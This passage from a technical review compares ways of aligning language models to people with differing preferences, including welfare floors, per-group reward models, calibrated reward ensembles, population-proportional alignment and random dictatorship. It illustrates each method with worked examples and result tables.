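A developer can avoid some of these problems by guaranteeing everyone a minimum and maximising the average subject to that guarantee. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, show how to calculate the result for choices between two options. They assume that person n's utility is a weighted sum of an option's features, with personal weights θₙ. Let α be the difference in features between the two options, and π the probability that the model picks the first. The model's impact is

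ψ = average of α × (π − ½) over the questions it will face.

The welfare of person n, measured as the gain over picking at random, is then θₙ · ψ, the sum of the products of matching entries. It is a complicated function of the model's parameters, but it is linear in ψ, and the achievable impacts form a convex set. Requiring a minimum welfare for each person therefore still leaves a linear optimisation problem. Its solution also maximises a weighted average of welfare, with extra weight only for people who would otherwise fall below their minimum.

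A floor of zero means nobody does worse than under random choice. In the aid example, this forces a coin flip, because any other policy leaves one group below the floor. If each person may lose up to half of their maximum possible gain, the chatbot can include the information 75% of the time, and average utility rises from 0.55 to 0.575. With many questions, a zero floor is less restrictive, because a person who loses on one question can gain on another.

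Wojtowicz and colleagues tested floors on the Community Alignment data, using 2,387 annotators and 15 features of each answer. Both maximising the average and ordinary RLHF left some people worse off than random choice would. The floors prevented this but lowered mean welfare, and tighter floors lowered it further. A small number of people accounted for most of that loss. The result is therefore still sensitive to extreme users, but the developer can choose how much mean welfare to give up to protect them.

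### Several models, or one for each user

If users want different things, a developer can give them different models. In the aid example, treating the two income groups separately raised the average to 0.68. The simplest general method is to cluster people by their choices and fit a reward model to each cluster.

Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026), in *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, split 21 people who had compared summaries of Reddit posts into two clusters, using a short list of numbers learned to describe each person's preferences. The reward models for the clusters ordered 53.2% and 52.7% of test pairs correctly, against 52.1% for one pooled model. The gain is tiny and has no margin of error, and the pooled model was barely better than guessing. The researchers call the study preliminary.

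Splitting the data has a cost. Suppose a developer has T ratings of an answer, divided equally among K groups. Let v be the variance of ratings within a group and b the variance between group means. The expected squared error is about b + v/T for one pooled mean and Kv/T for separate means, so separating the groups helps only if

b > (K − 1) × v/T.

If v is four times b, two groups need more than four ratings between them. With 1,000 users who each have their own model, the developer needs nearly 4,000 ratings of that one answer, about four from each user. Real users rarely rate a given answer even once, so a personal model has to use information from similar answers and similar people.

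The system also needs a way to choose the model that suits the current user. In the aid example, guessing each user's income group gives a higher average than always including the information only if the guesses are more than 69% accurate for both groups. Brodkey and colleagues note that assistants with user accounts can already use custom instructions, settings and stored memories. But using these to infer that someone is poor creates a sensitive record, and anyone who sees the chatbot's answer may be able to guess the inference. Letting users choose a model avoids the inference, but they need to understand the choices.

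### Pairwise calibrated rewards

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, keep several reward models without identifying or grouping anyone. They look for a weighted set of reward models, called an ensemble, in which the share of models that prefer one answer to another matches the share of people who do. If p is the people's share and p̂ the ensemble's, the ensemble is ε-pairwise calibrated when

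average of (p̂ − p)² ≤ ε

over prompts and pairs of answers. In the colour example, two reward models are enough. One ranks red, green, blue and has a weight of 0.4, and the other ranks blue, red, green and has a weight of 0.6.

The number of models needed depends on the required accuracy, not on the number of people. If a developer could copy the preferences of k people chosen at random, the expected squared error on a pair would be p(1 − p)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). So some set of 25 models achieves ε = 0.01, a typical error of 10 percentage points. Finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is computationally hard, even for one prompt with known vote shares.

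The researchers trained the first reward model on the vote shares and each later one on the remaining error, adjusting the weights each time. They fitted eight models, built on Llama 3 8B, to each of four datasets. Ensembles of two to four models were better calibrated on new prompts than is possible for any single reward model that gives a definite verdict on each pair. The gains tapered off at around six models.

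This benchmark is easier to beat than it seems. If a share q of people are in the majority on a pair, a single model's squared error is at least (1 − q)². An equally weighted ensemble of any reward model and its exact opposite predicts 50% for every pair, so its error is (q − 0.5)². The ensemble's error minus the single model's minimum is q − 0.75, so the ensemble beats the benchmark when the average majority share is below 75%. That share is 63% in MultiPref and 74% in HelpSteer2, so this useless ensemble would beat the benchmark on both datasets, though only just on HelpSteer2. The results on PersonalLLM (76%) and Reddit summaries (84%) are therefore more informative, but PersonalLLM's preferences come from models' scores, not people.

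A calibrated ensemble could also contain models with extreme views. Halpern and colleagues prove that one can remove outliers without losing much calibration, but their definition of an outlier can miss extreme models when people disagree a lot. A model is an outlier only if it disagrees with people more than twice as often as the best possible model does. On MultiPref, the best possible model disagrees with people 37% of the time, so an outlier would have to disagree more than 74% of the time. Even a model that always sides with the minority disagrees only 63% of the time. No model on MultiPref could count as an outlier, so the developer would have to look for extreme views in some other way.

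The reward models in an ensemble needn't represent real groups either, because different populations can produce the same vote shares. Suppose half of one population ranks three answers A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. In another population, half rank them B, A, C and half rank them C, A, B. Each pair of answers splits the vote evenly in both populations, but B is the top choice of nobody in the first and of half the people in the second. Halpern and colleagues accept this and aim only to reproduce the vote shares.

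The developer trains one language model on each reward model, and can then sample among the language models, combine their answers or let the user pick one. Sampling can again give users answers that suit someone else. Letting users pick avoids this, and the developer doesn't have to store user profiles because training needs only vote shares.

### Effects on other people

Giving every user what they want ignores other people affected by the answer. Halpern and colleagues prefer a small ensemble partly because they worry that extreme personalisation could reinforce biases and create echo chambers. Some decisions can't be personalised. Wojtowicz and colleagues study kidney allocation, where people disagree about which patient should get an organ, and only one patient can receive it even if each person has their own model.

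A common reply is to personalise only within limits that apply to everyone. This works well for tone, length and reading level, where the user bears nearly all the consequences. The developer still has to decide where to set the limits for everyone, and needs one of the other methods to do so.

### Changing the voting rule

Standard fitting and Nash learning can both give all the probability to an answer that 51% of people prefer. Random dictatorship instead picks one person at random and gives that person's favourite answer, so an answer that 20% of people rank first appears 20% of the time. This rule is strategyproof, meaning that nobody can gain by lying about their preferences, because a person's report only matters if they are picked, and then honesty gets them their favourite.

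Random dictatorship requires each person's first choice, and the two populations with identical vote shares show that pairwise data can't reveal this. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, therefore use an upper bound. Everyone who ranks an answer first prefers it to every rival, so the share who rank it first can't exceed its share of votes in its worst contest. Call this lowest share uᵢ for answer i. Population-proportional alignment gives answer i with probability

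uᵢ / (sum of all the u's).

In the colour example, red's worst result is 40%, against blue. Blue's worst is 60%, and green's is 0 because everyone prefers red to it. These add up to 1, so the rule gives red 40% of the time and blue 60%, which are their shares of first choices. With only two answers, the rule is always exactly proportional. In the two populations where every pair splits evenly, each of the three answers has u = 0.5 and gets a third of the probability. An answer that half the people rank first therefore gets two thirds of its fair share.

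Kim and colleagues prove that this kind of guarantee holds in general. Each answer's probability is at least its share of first choices divided by the sum of the u's, which a developer can calculate from the data. They also prove that a group can't misreport its preferences to raise its favourite answer's probability above (1 + w)/2, where w is the share of people who rank that answer first. The limit is 60% when w is a fifth, and the probability the group reaches is usually much lower.

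They tested the rule on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. Proportionality in the table is a film's probability divided by its share of first choices, taken for the film where this ratio is lowest.

| Method | Wins against a random film | Proportionality |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | 77.8% | 0 |
| Nash learning | 77.1% | 0 |
| Population-proportional alignment | 59.9% | 0.49 |

The win rate is lower because the method sometimes recommends films that only a minority likes. No method can be proportional and also always choose an answer that beats every other in a majority vote, because the two requirements conflict when users split 51–49. Kim and colleagues add a setting that gradually shifts probability towards answers with a high u, so a developer can choose a compromise.

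The results were weaker for a language model, Qwen2.5-3B, trained on comparisons from GPT-4.1. When the simulated groups differed in preferred style, proportionality rose from 0.38 with direct preference optimisation to 0.50, and the win rate fell from 84.8% to 84.0%. Proportionality rose only from 0.13 to 0.14 when the groups differed in expertise. GPT-4.1 also classified the outputs by group, which adds noise to these figures.

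A more serious weakness is that near-copies of an answer can distort the result. In their survey of alignment as social choice, Halpern and colleagues warn that language models produce many wordings of the same answer, often in arbitrary numbers. Suppose the aid example has ten wordings that include the information and one that omits it. Each of the ten has u = 0.2 and the other has u = 0.8, so the proportional rule includes the information 2/2.8, or 71%, of the time. With one wording of each answer, it includes the information 20% of the time. Random dictatorship stays at 20% in both cases. A developer should therefore group equivalent answers before applying the proportional rule.

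### What strategyproof rules cost

Wojtowicz and colleagues show that a developer can run a random dictatorship without storing a separate model for each person. If utilities are linear in the features, a single model that answers with suitable probabilities can give each person the same expected welfare as the random dictatorship, to any desired accuracy. They also describe a wider family of strategyproof rules, which settle each two-way question by counting the people who favour each side. These rules remove the incentive to exaggerate by ignoring the strength of preferences.

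Ordinary RLHF provably approaches a random dictatorship when people choose without mistakes and each person supplies the same share of the labels on every question. The model must also face the same kinds of questions in use as in training, and sample its answers from its fitted probabilities. This is consistent with the earlier examples of people gaining by misreporting under Borda, because the model there always gave the top-scoring answer, and a few false votes could change which answer that was.

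The main objection to random dictatorship is that a majority with weak preferences can do great harm to a minority with strong ones. In the aid example, random dictatorship gives an average utility of 0.52, which is worse than the 0.55 from a coin flip. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that there is no limit to the share of the possible gain it can lose. They reply that the loss was limited in all four of their datasets, which cover kidneys, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers. In the kidney and food data, people mostly agreed on the direction of their preferences but differed in how strong they were.

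That is encouraging, but they estimated strength from how consistently each person chose, which also depends on how careful the person was. The data could therefore fail to show the kind of minority the objection is about.

The table shows the result of each method in the aid example, assuming that each answer has only one wording and that people make no mistakes when choosing. Four methods include the information 20% of the time because, with two options, they all match the share of people who want it. With more options, their results can differ.

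| Method | Chance of including the information | Value to the 80% | Value to the 20% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise average utility | 100% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Predict the spread of ratings, then average them | 100% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Match the spread of opinion in the answers | 20% | 0.58 | 0.28 | 0.52 |
| Max-min over income groups | 50% | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Max-min over groups with the same mix of incomes | 100% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
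| One model for each income group | 0% for the 80%, 100% for the 20% | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| Pairwise calibrated models, sampled at random | 20% | 0.58 | 0.28 | 0.52 |
| Pairwise calibrated models, chosen by the user | 0% for the 80%, 100% for the 20% | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| Population-proportional alignment | 20% | 0.58 | 0.28 | 0.52 |
| Random dictatorship | 20% | 0.58 | 0.28 | 0.52 |
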